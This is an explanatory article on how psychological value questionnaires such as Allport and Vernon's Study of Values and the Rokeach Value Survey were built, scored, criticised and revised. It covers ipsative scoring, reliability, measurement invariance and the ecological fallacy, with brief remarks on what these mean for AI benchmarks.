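# How psychology's questionnaires for human values were revised and replaced, and what that means for AI benchmarks

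## How a value questionnaire works and how it is judged

A value questionnaire is a set of questions that researchers use to infer what a person or a whole population considers important in life. Psychologists have written such questionnaires since 1931, and political scientists and researchers who study culture began using the method in the 1960s. Researchers use the scores to explain how people vote or treat the environment, to compare nations, and to track how values change between generations. More recently, AI researchers have asked language models the same questions and turned some of the questionnaires into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with scoring rules for comparing models.

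Six instruments account for much of this work. An instrument here means a questionnaire and its scoring rules, and an item is one question or statement in the questionnaire.

| Instrument | First year | Main versions | What it measures | Scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of Values | 1931 | Editions of 1931, 1951, 1960 and 2003 | Relative strength of six interests, such as the theoretical, the economic and the religious | Persons |
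| Rokeach Value Survey | 1967 | Forms D and E, each with two lists of 18 values | Order of importance of 36 values | Persons |
| Hofstede's Values Survey Module | 1980 | Versions of 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013 | National culture, on four dimensions at first and later six | Countries |
| Inglehart's postmaterialism index | 1970 | Four-item and twelve-item forms | Priority of material security or of freedom and self-expression | Persons and countries |
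| Schwartz's value surveys | 1992 | Schwartz Value Survey; Portrait Values Questionnaire in several lengths | Ten basic values, later nineteen | Persons; countries under a separate theory |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 2008 | 30-item form; second version of 2023 | Weight of moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty | Persons |

Only some of the later questionnaires built on earlier ones. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) traces some of the borrowing: Shalom Schwartz started from Milton Rokeach's 36 values, and Geert Hofstede adopted part of Rokeach's idea of what a value is. But Ronald Inglehart started from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire grew out of a theory of moral psychology. The questionnaires overlap in time and purpose, and several are still in use. Hanel and his co-authors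 gave five of the six to a single group of students.

### What counts as a value

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as goals that people think desirable across many situations, that vary in importance, and that a person or group uses as "guiding principles". *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) describes two other definitions. Rokeach called a value an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one end state, is preferable to its opposite, while Hofstede called it a broad tendency to prefer some states of affairs to others. In all three definitions, values are general and people hold them in some order of priority.

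Values are more general than attitudes. An attitude is an evaluation of a particular thing, such as a planned airport, and it may express a value, as when people oppose the airport out of concern for nature. The European Social Survey (2023) gives obedience and honesty as examples of values because they can matter at work, at school, in sport or in politics, and with strangers as much as with family. A preference is weaker still. Schwartz counts security and independence as values but not thirst, and not a liking for blue ties, because people do not use it to judge other people's conduct.

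A moral judgment, by contrast, is a verdict that an act or person is right or wrong. People often base these verdicts on their values, and Oyserman (2015) notes in *Values, Psychology of* that the values used this way seem to affect people more viscerally than other values do. But many values are not moral. Someone can value excitement or wealth without thinking it wrong for a neighbour to live quietly. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire therefore covers a narrower range of topics than Schwartz's surveys, though they overlap on some, such as concern for others.

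These distinctions are easier to draw in a definition than in a questionnaire. Rokeach complained that the Study of Values measured attitudes, because its items dealt with particular controversies. An abstract word such as "freedom" avoids that objection, but two people may rate it equally and mean different things by it. As with other self-report measures, respondents may also be unaware of what they value, or may give the answer they think the questioner would approve of.

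The central difficulty is validity, or how far a score reflects the construct (the thing the scale is meant to measure). Nobody can observe a value directly, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, mainly whether scores match the behaviour they would expect. In Hanel and colleagues' student sample, the score for protecting nature on Schwartz's questionnaire correlated at 0.48 with reports of environmentally friendly habits. That is respectable evidence, but the same students supplied both measures, and a student who likes to appear green could have inflated both.

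### Ranking and rating

Respondents can either rank values against one another or rate each one separately. This choice determines what a score can mean.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three values from 0 (not important) to 7 (supremely important). They then rank the three values, and the researcher gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third.

| | Honesty | Freedom | Security | Total |
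|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, rating | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Ben, rating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Ana, rank points | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben, rank points | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Ana rated honesty 6 and Ben rated it 4, so by their ratings Ana cares about it more. But honesty gets 3 rank points from Ben and only 2 from Ana, because Ana put freedom even higher. Security gets one point from each of them, although Ana rated it 5 and Ben rated it 2. Each person's rank points for the three values always add up to 6, so the score for honesty can rise only if the score for another value falls. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, from the Latin for "self". Ben's 3 means that he ranks honesty first among his own values. It cannot mean that he cares about honesty more than Ana does, because the ranking doesn't record how much either of them cares. Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, gives the example of two people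 who rank three occupations identically, although one likes all three and the other dreads them all.

The fixed total also distorts the correlations between scores. If scores always sum to the same number, the variance of the total is zero. With *k* scores of equal variance, this forces their average correlation to be −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.5 for three values and −0.2 for six. A negative correlation between economic and religious values in ranked data is therefore due in part to the scoring rule. Brown explains in *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice* that the problem comes from treating relative positions as absolute, and that newer statistical models avoid it by modelling each choice as a comparison between two underlying strengths of preference. Scores from those models can support comparisons between people. The severity of the problem varies in practice. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis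 of 49 samples that had taken both forced-choice and ordinary personality tests, found considerable variation in the degree of ipsativity.

Ratings have a different problem, because a researcher can't tell from them whether Ana cares more than Ben about everything or just tends to give higher numbers. Forced choice removes the effect of that habit, since nobody can put every value first. A researcher who has only ratings can remove it by subtracting each person's average, which gives Ana 0 for honesty (6 − 6) and Ben +1 (4 − 3). But each person's adjusted scores sum to zero, so they are ipsative, like forced-choice scores, and the subtraction also removes any real difference in how much Ana and Ben care about the three values overall.

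Schwartz still chose to have people rate values rather than rank them. Rating allows ties and longer lists, and it lets respondents mark a value as one they oppose, which matters when one culture prizes a value that another condemns. Schwartz also argued that people seldom weigh their values against each other as sharply as ranking requires, though Sandra Ball-Rokeach and William Loges disagreed in the same journal issue. To help respondents use the scale consistently, Schwartz's survey has them first pick out their most and least important values, then rate the others in between.

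### Internal consistency and factor structure

Most instruments use several items for each construct and combine the answers into one score, a scale. The usual check on a scale is its internal consistency, or how far its items vary together, and the usual measure of that is Cronbach's alpha. The standardized form, as *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives it, is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

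where *k* is the number of items and *r* the mean correlation between them. Four items with a mean correlation of 0.30 give 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63.

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.70 as a pass mark. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, argues that the figure means little without the number of items. An alpha of 0.80 requires a mean correlation between items of 0.57 if the scale has three items, but only 0.28 if it has ten. Researchers can raise alpha by adding items, or by asking nearly the same thing twice, without measuring the construct any better.

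Alpha can also fall below zero, so it cannot be read as a proportion. If four items have a mean correlation of −0.10, alpha is −0.4 / 0.7, or −0.57; two items that correlate at −0.5 give −2. Nichols (1999), in *My Coefficient*, lists the usual causes. The researcher may have forgotten to reverse the scoring of items with opposite wording, or a small sample may have produced negative correlations by chance. Otherwise, the items do not measure one thing and should not be added up.

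A decent alpha does not establish that the items measure one thing. Cortina compares two groups of four items. In one, every pair correlates at 0.30. In the other, the first two items correlate at 0.70, as do the last two, and every other pair correlates at 0.10. Both groups have a mean correlation of 0.30 and an alpha of 0.63, but the second contains two clusters. This pattern of clusters is called the factor structure. Researchers recover it by factor analysis, which represents the correlations among many items as the effect of a few underlying variables, called factors. An item's loading measures how strongly its answers follow a factor. Exploratory factor analysis looks for a grouping that fits the data, while confirmatory factor analysis tests a grouping specified beforehand. If a theory has five values and the answers form two clusters, either the theory or the items need work, but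 researchers can't tell which from the factor analysis alone.

### Comparing groups

A scale that works in one country may work differently in another. Measurement invariance is the condition that it works the same way in both, and the standard test starts from a simple model of how each answer arises:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the value's score is zero. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe the levels of invariance from least to most strict. Configural invariance requires only that the same items group together in each country, and it doesn't permit any comparison of scores. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which lets researchers compare relationships, such as whether concern for security rises as steeply with age in Germany as in the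 United States. To compare averages, they need scalar invariance, which adds equal intercepts.

Suppose two countries value politeness equally, at 4 on the underlying scale, and an item about politeness has a loading of 1 in both. If the intercept is 0 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, perhaps because the translation sounds milder, the average answers will be 4 and 4.5. The item causes this half-point difference. Unequal loadings distort differences between people. If the loading is 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second, the same difference in how much two people value politeness looks half as large in the second country.

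Researchers impose the equalities one set at a time and check whether the model still fits. A common rule allows a drop of about 0.01 in the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1. Leitgöb and colleagues report that full invariance is rare in survey data, and many studies instead accept partial invariance, in which at least two items per scale work the same way in every group. Newer methods allow small differences throughout, or a few large ones. Researchers disagree about whether country comparisons need invariance at all, mainly in debates over Inglehart's index and its successors.

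The populations used to develop an instrument matter for the same reason. Psychologists have long relied on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Rokeach drew up the 36 values partly from interviews in Michigan and did not claim that the list was universal. Schwartz's 1994 evidence was far broader, with 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, but 83 of the 97 samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students. Finding the same structure among teachers in many countries is good evidence that it holds across languages and cultures, but not that it holds across levels of schooling.

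### Persons and countries

A score can describe one person or the average of a national sample, and a relationship between scores at one level need not hold at the other. Suppose three countries have three inhabitants each, who rate hard work and leisure, in that order. The ratings are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) in the first country, (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4) in the second, and (7, 9), (8, 8) and (9, 7) in the third. Within each country, people who rate work higher rate leisure lower. But the national averages are (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8), so countries with higher average ratings for work also have higher average ratings for leisure.

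In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that foreign birth and illiteracy in the United States had a correlation of +0.12 among individuals but −0.53 among states, because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Assuming that a relationship among groups also holds among their members is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* (2014) finds this fallacy in articles from leading journals in five business disciplines, which had applied national culture scores to individuals or organizations. The items in a Hofstede scale correlate with one another across national averages, but they do not correlate in the same way across individuals.

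How to judge a value questionnaire depends on whether it is used to measure people or countries. When Hanel and colleagues gave Hofstede's module to 271 psychology students in Cardiff, no scale had an alpha above 0.29, and they dropped the module from their analysis. That was the right decision for a study of individuals, but the low alphas are poor evidence against the module as a measure of countries, which requires consistency among national averages. We can also infer little about any one citizen from even a good national score. Steinert cites research in which values varied more within societies than between them.

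### Four kinds of change

When a questionnaire is revised, whether old scores can still be compared with new ones depends on what changed. The mildest change is rewording, such as replacing a dated example in the Study of Values. The construct and the scoring stay the same, and researchers can give both versions to the same people and check whether the items keep their loadings and intercepts.

Changing a questionnaire's format can even change how people compare with each other. Ana and Ben swapped places on honesty when the researcher switched from rating to ranking, though neither had changed their mind. Schwartz later changed the format in another way. Instead of rating abstract words, respondents read short descriptions of a person and marked how similar that person was to them.

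A change in the theory changes which scores a questionnaire reports. In 2012 Schwartz and co-authors divided the circle of values into nineteen parts instead of ten. They split self-direction, for example, into freedom of thought and freedom of action, so a person who had one score for it under the old scheme has two under the new one. Schwartz regards values as a continuum, like the colour spectrum, so neither ten nor nineteen is the true number.

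All of these are revisions, which keep the instrument's name. In a replacement, researchers adopt a different instrument, which may share no items with the old one that could link their scores. Replacement does not prove that the earlier instrument failed, since researchers may have switched to study something else. The four kinds of change can also occur together. Schwartz's first survey replaced Rokeach's in much research. It reused many of Rokeach's values, but it used ratings instead of rankings and added a theory of how values conflict, which Rokeach had never worked out.

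## The Study of Values, 1931 to 2003

The psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published the Study of Values in 1931, and it remained the standard questionnaire on values for more than thirty years. They took its six scales from the German philosopher Eduard Spranger, who held that we understand people best through what they value. Flitner (1998), in *Kampf der Professoren*, dates the first version of Spranger's theory to a 1914 essay. Spranger followed it with a book, which appeared in English in 1928.

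### Spranger's six types

The descriptions below follow Sidanius (1974), a review of research on values. The sample answers come from the 1931 questionnaire, which Doig (1951) examined item by item in a master's thesis.

| Type | Main concern | An answer that scores for it |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Discovering truth | Would choose to be a mathematician |
| Economic | Usefulness and wealth | Would choose to be a sales manager |
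| Aesthetic | Form and harmony | Enjoys ballet most at the theatre |
| Social | Love of people | Enjoys plays about human suffering and love |
| Political | Power, in any field | Enjoys plays about the lives of great men |
| Religious | Unity with the cosmos | Would choose to be a clergyman |

Spranger's six types of people were idealizations. In *Types of Men*, he compares them to a perfect cube or a body falling in a vacuum, which nobody expects to find in nature. He isolated one tendency, imagined it in its pure form, and then related it back to the whole person and to that person's history and circumstances. Allport and Vernon's questionnaire gives the relative strength of the six tendencies in one person but leaves out the history and circumstances.

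Some of the labels are also broader than the everyday words. Spranger classed explorers and pioneers as political types because they enjoy conquering obstacles, and he saw sport as partly an outlet for the same instinct. This is why a respondent earns political points for choosing to spend a holiday playing in a tennis tournament, or for admiring the aviators Charles Lindbergh and Richard Byrd for conquering the forces of nature.

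### How the scoring works

The questionnaire has 45 items. In 30 of them, respondents choose between two answers by dividing three points. Someone who would much rather be a banker than a politician gives 3 points to the banker (economic) and 0 to the politician (political), while someone with a slight preference gives 2 and 1. In the other 15 items, respondents rank four answers, giving 4 points to their favourite and 1 to the answer they like least. One of these items concerns the chief aim of a good government. A respondent might rank the answers like this:

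| Aim of government | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the poor, the sick and the old | Social | 4 |
| Bringing ethical principles into policy | Religious | 3 |
| Developing industry and trade | Economic | 2 |
| Winning prestige among nations | Political | 1 |

The item adds nothing to this person's theoretical or aesthetic score. Each value appears in 20 answers across the questionnaire, ten in the pairs and ten in the sets of four, so its raw score can range from 10 to 70.

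Respondents distribute 3 points within each of the 30 pairs and 10 points within each of the 15 sets of four, so the six scores always total (30 × 3) + (15 × 10) = 240, or 40 per value on average. Pack (1973) notes in *The Measurement of Values* that scorers also add or subtract a small correction for each value, but these corrections cancel out across the six. A group's six average scores also total 240. If a class of theology students averages 46 on the religious scale, its other five averages must total 194, or 38.8 each on average, even if the students care as much about art and science as anyone else does.

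The six scores are ipsative because they always add up to the same total, and this pushes the average correlation between them towards −0.2. The 15 correlations that Allport, Vernon and Gardner Lindzey published in 1960 for a sample of 100 women averaged −0.18. A few were positive, including 0.27 between the social and religious scores and 0.18 between the economic and political scores. The three researchers thought these too weak to suggest that fewer than six types would be enough. Sidanius found this reasoning peculiar, because the scoring lowers every correlation and the true relationships are probably stronger.

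Factor analyses support Sidanius on this point. Four studies of the questionnaire or a closely related one each found three or four main factors instead of six. Three analysed the ipsative scores, so the scoring may have shaped their results. But the fourth, by Walter Lurie, used a separate set of 144 items and scored each value independently. It still found a single factor for utility and power, combining Spranger's economic and political types. The six scales may therefore divide people's values more finely than their answers justify.

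### Did people choose for the expected reasons?

Allport and Vernon tested the questionnaire on groups whose values they thought they could predict. Theology students had strikingly high religious scores, students of literature and languages had high aesthetic scores, and business students had high economic scores. Most later studies found similar differences between occupations and between college subjects. The social scale was weaker than the others, and in 1933 Allport and Hadley Cantril conceded that its scores were unreliable. In the 1951 edition the two halves of the social scale agreed well, with a split-half reliability of 0.90, but its scores were still the least stable over a month.

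Differences between groups don't show that the questionnaire describes individuals accurately. Doig tested this by asking 30 people, all graduates or professionals, to fill in the 1931 edition and explain each choice. Some items worked well. All eight people who favoured ballet gave an aesthetic reason. Preferring to teach law rather than economics earned political points, but none of the 16 people with that preference gave a reason that Doig could connect with power. Six clearly had other motives, such as an interest in people or in abstract ideas, and the other answers were too vague to judge. Of the 13 who would spend a holiday in secluded country with fine scenery, eight did not have the scenery in mind, and most of the 13 just wanted to get out of the city and rest.

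Doig's sample was small, one person decided which reasons counted, and many answers fitted neither category. Still, the interviews show how a questionnaire can separate theology students from business students while misdescribing many people in both groups. If one person picks law out of interest in power and another out of interest in philosophy, the resulting errors may partly cancel in a group average but remain in each person's score.

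The religious scale had a more basic problem. Spranger's religious person seeks unity with the whole of existence, and may do so by withdrawing from the world. The questionnaire instead has answers about sermons and about giving money to one's church. Allport and Vernon admitted that such activities are not exclusively religious in Spranger's sense, but said they had trouble finding better ones in a Western culture. They kept the items partly because the answers were consistent with one another. This is weak support, since regular churchgoers would answer them consistently whether or not they sought unity with the whole of existence.

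### Revisions and rivals

Revised editions followed in 1951 and 1960. Allport, Vernon and Lindzey wrote in *Study of Values* that the third edition was meant to measure the "relative prominence" of six interests or motives, so the theory had not changed.

The items in Doig's thesis and Sidanius's review show how the wording changed. In the 1931 edition, respondents could choose a friend who "shows refinement and emotional sensitivity", which earned aesthetic points. Eight of the 18 people who chose this answer in Doig's interviews had something else in mind, usually sympathy or good character. The later version has "artistic and emotional sensitivity", which points more clearly to the aesthetic type. An item about the aim of science also changed from "pure truth" to "truth". Two of Doig's respondents had taken "pure truth" to refer to philosophy rather than science.

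In the early 1970s the questionnaire still dominated research on values. Sidanius called it beyond doubt the best established and most studied scale in the field. Pack reported that most empirical work on values was based on it, but thought the doubts about its validity were serious enough to call much of that work into question.

Some items were also tied to the society of their time. One item asks how a man who works in business all week can best spend Sunday, and one possible answer is to hear a good sermon. Another asks whether people should read the Bible for its mythology and literary style rather than as revelation. *Values Survey*, a short adaptation meant to illustrate Allport's theory, replaces the businessman with "someone who works all week" and Sunday with the weekend.

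Researchers also had newer instruments to choose from, including Rokeach's survey of 1967. In one thesis, for example, Pack gave 208 college students in Vancouver five sets of value questions, including Rokeach's two lists, but left out the Study of Values and criticized its ipsative scoring at length. Rokeach's rankings are ipsative too, but Pack kept the two lists by asking students to rate the values instead of ranking them. Pack had decided to drop any questionnaire that was too hard to convert to ratings. The Study of Values would take much more work to convert than a list of single values, because each of its 45 items sets one value against others.

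Dated items and newer alternatives could both have led researchers to give up the Study of Values, since a researcher who finds an item embarrassing has more reason to switch when an alternative exists. But Pack objected mainly to the ipsative scoring, which new wording would not have changed.

According to Steinert, values had little place in mainstream psychology between the 1970s and the 1990s, which would also have reduced the use of any value questionnaire. Rokeach was among the few who kept studying values outside the mainstream.

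### The fourth edition and items that age

Kopelman, Rovenpor and Guan (2003) constructed a fourth edition of the *Study of Values*, 43 years after the third. Items that name famous people make such an old questionnaire difficult to update. In one item from the 1931 edition, respondents say how much Florence Nightingale, Napoleon, Henry Ford and Charles Darwin interest them. Interest in Nightingale adds to the social score, Napoleon to the political, Ford to the economic and Darwin to the theoretical.

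Ford was an ambiguous choice even in 1951. Of the 25 people in Doig's study who explained their interest in him, 12 gave an economic reason. Five admired him for overcoming obstacles, which is closer to Spranger's political type, and two saw him as a humanitarian. Darwin worked better. Of the 26 reasons people gave, 15 were theoretical and only one clearly did not fit. An item that names a celebrity measures interest in a value together with whatever that person is known for at the time, so what it measures changes with the person's reputation, even if the wording stays the same.

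The item about Lindbergh and Byrd had a related problem. Respondents were asked why such exploits seemed significant, and the most popular answer in Doig's interviews was the political one, that they were conquests over nature. Doig suspected that most people would see the flights that way whatever their own values, and that the example therefore favoured the political score.

Replacing a name can also affect the other answers in a set of four. If a new edition swapped Ford for a more admired business leader, anyone who ranked the new name higher than Ford would have to rank another name lower. Darwin might lose points even though nobody had become less interested in science, and the theoretical score alone would not show why.

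Researchers can measure the effect of new wording by giving the old and new versions to the same people, because differences in people's values then cannot explain a difference in the average scores. If they instead compared new students with published results from 1960 and found lower religious scores, they could not tell whether students had become less religious or the new items were harder to agree with. AI researchers who revise a benchmark could likewise test the same models on both versions.

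Even then, the two sets of scores would not match perfectly. When people took the unchanged 1951 edition twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.89 on average. A researcher should therefore judge the agreement between an old and a new version against about 0.89, not 1.

Such a study would measure the effect of changing a name, but not how much Ford's reputation had changed while the name stayed the same. Measuring that would have required giving the Ford wording to comparable students decades apart. Either kind of change matters less for a whole scale than for a single item. Ranking Ford one place higher or lower changes a person's economic score by only one point, compared with an average total of 40, and shifts in different items can offset one another.

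Concrete items still have an advantage. Allport and Vernon built the questionnaire on the idea that people reveal their values when they judge particular situations. Almost everyone can endorse both knowledge and beauty in the abstract. Deciding whether a city's schools should spend their money on laboratories or on music is harder, and the choice gives some evidence of which value takes priority. Doig's interviews count against this argument, because people often decided for reasons unrelated to the value in question. Rokeach thought such items measured attitudes, so he used abstract words instead.

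## The Rokeach Value Survey

Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist who worked at Michigan State University in the 1960s, asked people directly about named values. His Rokeach Value Survey of 1967 has two lists of 18 values, and respondents rank the values in each list by importance. He set out the theory behind it in a 1973 book, *The Nature of Human Values*.

### Standards and attitudes

*Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types* (de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues, 2022) lists five assumptions that came with Rokeach's definition of a value as an enduring belief about which ways of acting or end states are "personally or socially preferable": people have relatively few values; everyone has the same ones, to different degrees; people rank them in an order of priority that changes slowly; culture, institutions and personality shape that order; and its effects appear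 in all social behaviour. The first two assumptions matter most for the questionnaire because, if everyone has the same few values, one short list will do for everyone and only the order will differ.

Rokeach also saw a value as a standard of what ought to be. Hanel and colleagues describe this as the basis of the complaint that the Study of Values measured attitudes. Someone who would rather teach law than economics has expressed a preference about jobs, and the researcher has to guess which standard lies behind it. Hollen makes the same objection in *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a 1967 thesis that Rokeach supervised, arguing that Allport and Vernon never explained why interests should reveal values. Hollen points out that two people may both be interested in civil rights but have quite different values in mind.

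Asking people directly about their priorities has its own risks, since they may not know them. When Allport and Vernon compared scores on their questionnaire with people's ratings of themselves and with judges' ratings, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.69. They attributed the low correlations to the raters' unfamiliarity with the six concepts. Rokeach's everyday words partly avoid that problem, because most people understand "honest" better than "theoretical" in Spranger's sense. But familiar words don't correct the answers of a respondent who sincerely believes that honesty comes first and acts otherwise.

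### The two lists and the ranking task

Rokeach called end states worth attaining terminal values and desirable ways of behaving instrumental values.

| Terminal values | Instrumental values |
|---|---|
| A comfortable life | Ambitious |
| An exciting life | Broadminded |
| A sense of accomplishment | Capable |
| A world at peace | Cheerful |
| A world of beauty | Clean |
| Equality | Courageous |
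| Family security | Forgiving |
| Freedom | Helpful |
| Happiness | Honest |
| Inner harmony | Imaginative |
| Mature love | Independent |
| National security | Intellectual |
| Pleasure | Logical |
| Salvation | Loving |
| Self-respect | Obedient |
| Social recognition | Polite |
| True friendship | Responsible |
| Wisdom | Self-controlled |

Short phrases in parentheses explain the words, such as "brotherhood, equal opportunity for all" for equality. Respondents rank the terminal values from 1 to 18 by importance as guiding principles in their lives, then do the same with the instrumental values.

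Instrumental values serve terminal ones, but not in fixed pairs. A person might be honest for the sake of friendship, self-respect or salvation. Because respondents rank each list separately, a researcher can't tell whether someone puts honesty above freedom. The lists also overlap more than the definitions suggest, since "mature love" is a terminal value and "loving" is an instrumental one.

The lists name no celebrities or current controversies, which makes the survey easier to repeat unchanged. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) drew on national data from the United States. Survey organizations had collected rankings of both lists in 1968 and 1971, and of the same 18 terminal values in 1974 and 1981.

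### How Rokeach chose the 36 values

Rokeach had no theory from which to derive a list of values, so he aimed for broad coverage. Schwartz recounts that Rokeach collected values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits. He then cut the list down to values that differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible with one another.

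Hollen's thesis describes an early stage of this work, when each list had only 12 values. Some of them, such as "maturity" and "tender", are not in the later lists of 18. Rokeach's group removed near-synonyms and values that correlated highly with others. They also removed any value that nearly everyone ranked very high or very low, and any that did not distinguish between known groups of college students.

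These rules are sensible for telling people apart, but they can reduce coverage of important values, because they exclude any value that almost everyone puts near the top.

Rokeach wanted the 36 values to be "reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable", but wrote in 1973 that "no claim can yet be made" that they were. Braithwaite and Law (1985) tested the list's coverage and found qualified support for it. The main gaps they found were physical well-being and individual rights, and the list also lacked thriftiness and carefreeness. The omission of physical well-being is hard to excuse, because health was the fourth most frequent answer when the psychologist M. B. Smith asked people what they thought important in life, in a 1949 study that Hollen describes. At least one later version of the list includes health. The gap in individual rights is narrower, since the list already includes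 freedom and equality.

Rokeach was cautious enough not to overclaim, but researchers still can't use his survey to measure how much people care about their health. There are also doubts about one value the list includes. De Wet and colleagues left out "salvation" when they gave Rokeach's values to students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa, because they feared that people without a Protestant background would struggle with the word or suspect the researchers of pushing a particular worldview. If they were right, the assumption that everyone has the same values is wrong for at least one of the 36, or for the word Rokeach chose for it.

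### One word, several meanings

Gibbins and Walker found in *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey* that people who rank the same word may have different things in mind. One respondent might put freedom first while thinking of free speech, and another while thinking of low taxes. Rokeach had criticized the Study of Values because researchers had to guess which value lay behind an answer. With single words, researchers know which value a respondent chose but may still have to guess what the respondent meant by it.

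Rokeach's group had run into this problem by 1966. Students who ranked the lists of 12 said some of the words were ambiguous, so the group added explanatory phrases, expecting people's rankings to become more consistent over time. Hollen gave the new version to students at Michigan State and retested them seven weeks later. Their rankings were less consistent than those from the old version.

The phrases may not have caused the drop in consistency, because the group had also replaced some of the values, and different students took the two versions. Consistency is also a poor test of whether people understand a word as the researcher does. Someone who always takes "freedom" to mean low taxes will rank it consistently. Rokeach kept explanatory phrases in the final survey.

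Hollen's thesis also reports that, for the version without phrases, the median correlation between a student's first and second rankings was 0.65 on both lists. For comparison, Hollen calculated that the correlation would be 0.62 if each of the 12 values moved three places. Values at the top and bottom of a student's list moved less than those in the middle, as one would expect if people know what they care about most and least and order the rest somewhat arbitrarily.

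Some of the movement may have been real change, since abstract words could pick up small shifts that a question about holidays or careers would miss. But Hollen attributed most of it to the scales themselves, and concluded that these early lists of 12 could separate groups but were too unreliable for correlational work. *Measuring Value Choices* (Jacoby, 2011) describes the retest correlations in Rokeach's later research as quite robust. Still, Hanel and colleagues found the reliability of the full survey too low among their students, and dropped it from their main analysis along with Hofstede's module.

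### The search for fewer factors

A list of 36 values is awkward to work with, so researchers tried to reduce it to a few broader values. Rokeach thought it "unlikely" that anyone could do this effectively. But he had picked the values partly because they correlated so little with one another, and values that barely correlate will not form strong factors. The failure to find a smaller set may therefore be due as much to how he selected the values as to how people's values are organized.

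Later attempts did not agree. In *The Factorial Validity of a Modified Rokeach Value Survey*, Posner and Munson (1980) had students, parents, businessmen and people from the general population rate the values instead of ranking them. The answers fell into two distinct categories in all four samples, which gives some support to Rokeach's division into two lists. A 1977 study by Vinson and colleagues analysed both formats and needed three times as many factors to account for the ratings as for the rankings. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on an experiment in the American General Social Survey, faults Vinson's team for ignoring that rankings are ipsative, meaning that ranking one value higher forces another lower.

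The ranks from 1 to 18 always add up to 171, so anyone who knows 17 of a person's ranks can work out the last one. Ordinary factor analysis cannot properly handle this dependency. The fixed total also lowers the average correlation between values, but only to about −0.06, compared with −0.2 in the Study of Values. With ratings, by contrast, values can correlate positively just because some people rate nearly everything as important and others don't.

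So the two formats can yield different factors even if nobody's values differ. Johnston (1995), in *The Rokeach Value Survey*, therefore abandoned factor analysis and instead had American college students sort the values, then used multidimensional scaling, which places similar items near each other on a map.

The conflicting results mean that the survey had no agreed way of combining its 36 answers into fewer scores, but they are not good evidence that Rokeach's values lack any structure. Rokeach suggested some groupings, such as personal values like salvation and social ones like world peace, but never worked out how the groups should relate to each other.

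### Ranking against rating

Rokeach made people rank values because, in Hollen's account, he held that one of the main functions of values is to settle conflicts between preferences. On this view, valuing consists of choosing between good things, so a questionnaire should not let people avoid the choice. A person who takes a dull job for the sake of family security has to give up some excitement, and ranking reproduces that choice. A person who rates both values as very important has not shown which one they would give up.

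William Rankin and Joel Grube compared rankings and ratings of values in 1980. According to the General Social Survey report, which reviews this experiment and several others, rankings were slightly more stable over time, though the differences tended to be small. But ratings had somewhat higher predictive validity, meaning they better predicted other things about the person. A slight gain in stability matters little if the scores predict less. Ratings may predict better because they preserve how much a person cares about a value, which rankings do not.

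Ranking and rating often give similar average results. In a 1980 General Social Survey experiment, interviewers asked randomly chosen groups of American adults either to sort 13 desirable qualities in children by importance or to rate each one on a five-point scale. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that parents in the two groups put the qualities in a similar average order, but that the underlying structure of their answers differed. A researcher could use either format to find out what a population cares about most, but the choice could change the results of a study of how one value relates to another.

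Jacoby tested Rokeach's underlying assumption that people have an order of priority among their values. In 2006, a sample of 1,000 Americans saw every possible set of three from five political values: freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. They picked the most and least important value in each set, so they compared each pair of values three times over the full series. If people had no real priorities, their choices would be erratic or would form a cycle, with freedom above equality, equality above order and order above freedom. After the November election, respondents ranked all five values directly. Jacoby concluded that people build an order from choices between pairs, and that a simple ranking captures it quite accurately.

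This is good evidence that rankings record people's choices, at least for short lists. Five values make only 10 pairs, whereas one of Rokeach's lists of 18 makes 153, and Hollen's students ranked the middle of a list of 12 inconsistently. Jacoby's respondents also had to choose in both tasks, so the agreement between their answers doesn't show that they weigh values against each other when no researcher is asking. Schwartz disagreed with Rokeach's defenders about whether people do this.

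Ratings were also more convenient. Munson and McIntyre estimated in 1979 that ranking takes three times as long, and Jacoby notes that it may be impossible over the telephone. Schwartz had argued that rating may come closer to how people actually make choices, so Jacoby overstates the case in saying that researchers adopted ratings for practical reasons, without anyone having argued that they were better in theory. Online surveys have since made ranking much easier, and newer statistical methods can handle ipsative scores, so the practical objections to ranking are weaker than they were in 1980.

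### What later questionnaires kept

Schwartz's first survey kept much of Rokeach's. Respondents still judged each value as "a guiding principle in my life", and many of the words were the same. Schwartz changed Rokeach's definition only modestly, calling values goals rather than beliefs. He also kept the two lists, with nouns in the first and adjectives in the second, but ignored the division when grouping the answers. The score for self-direction, for example, combines "freedom" from the first list with "curious" from the second.

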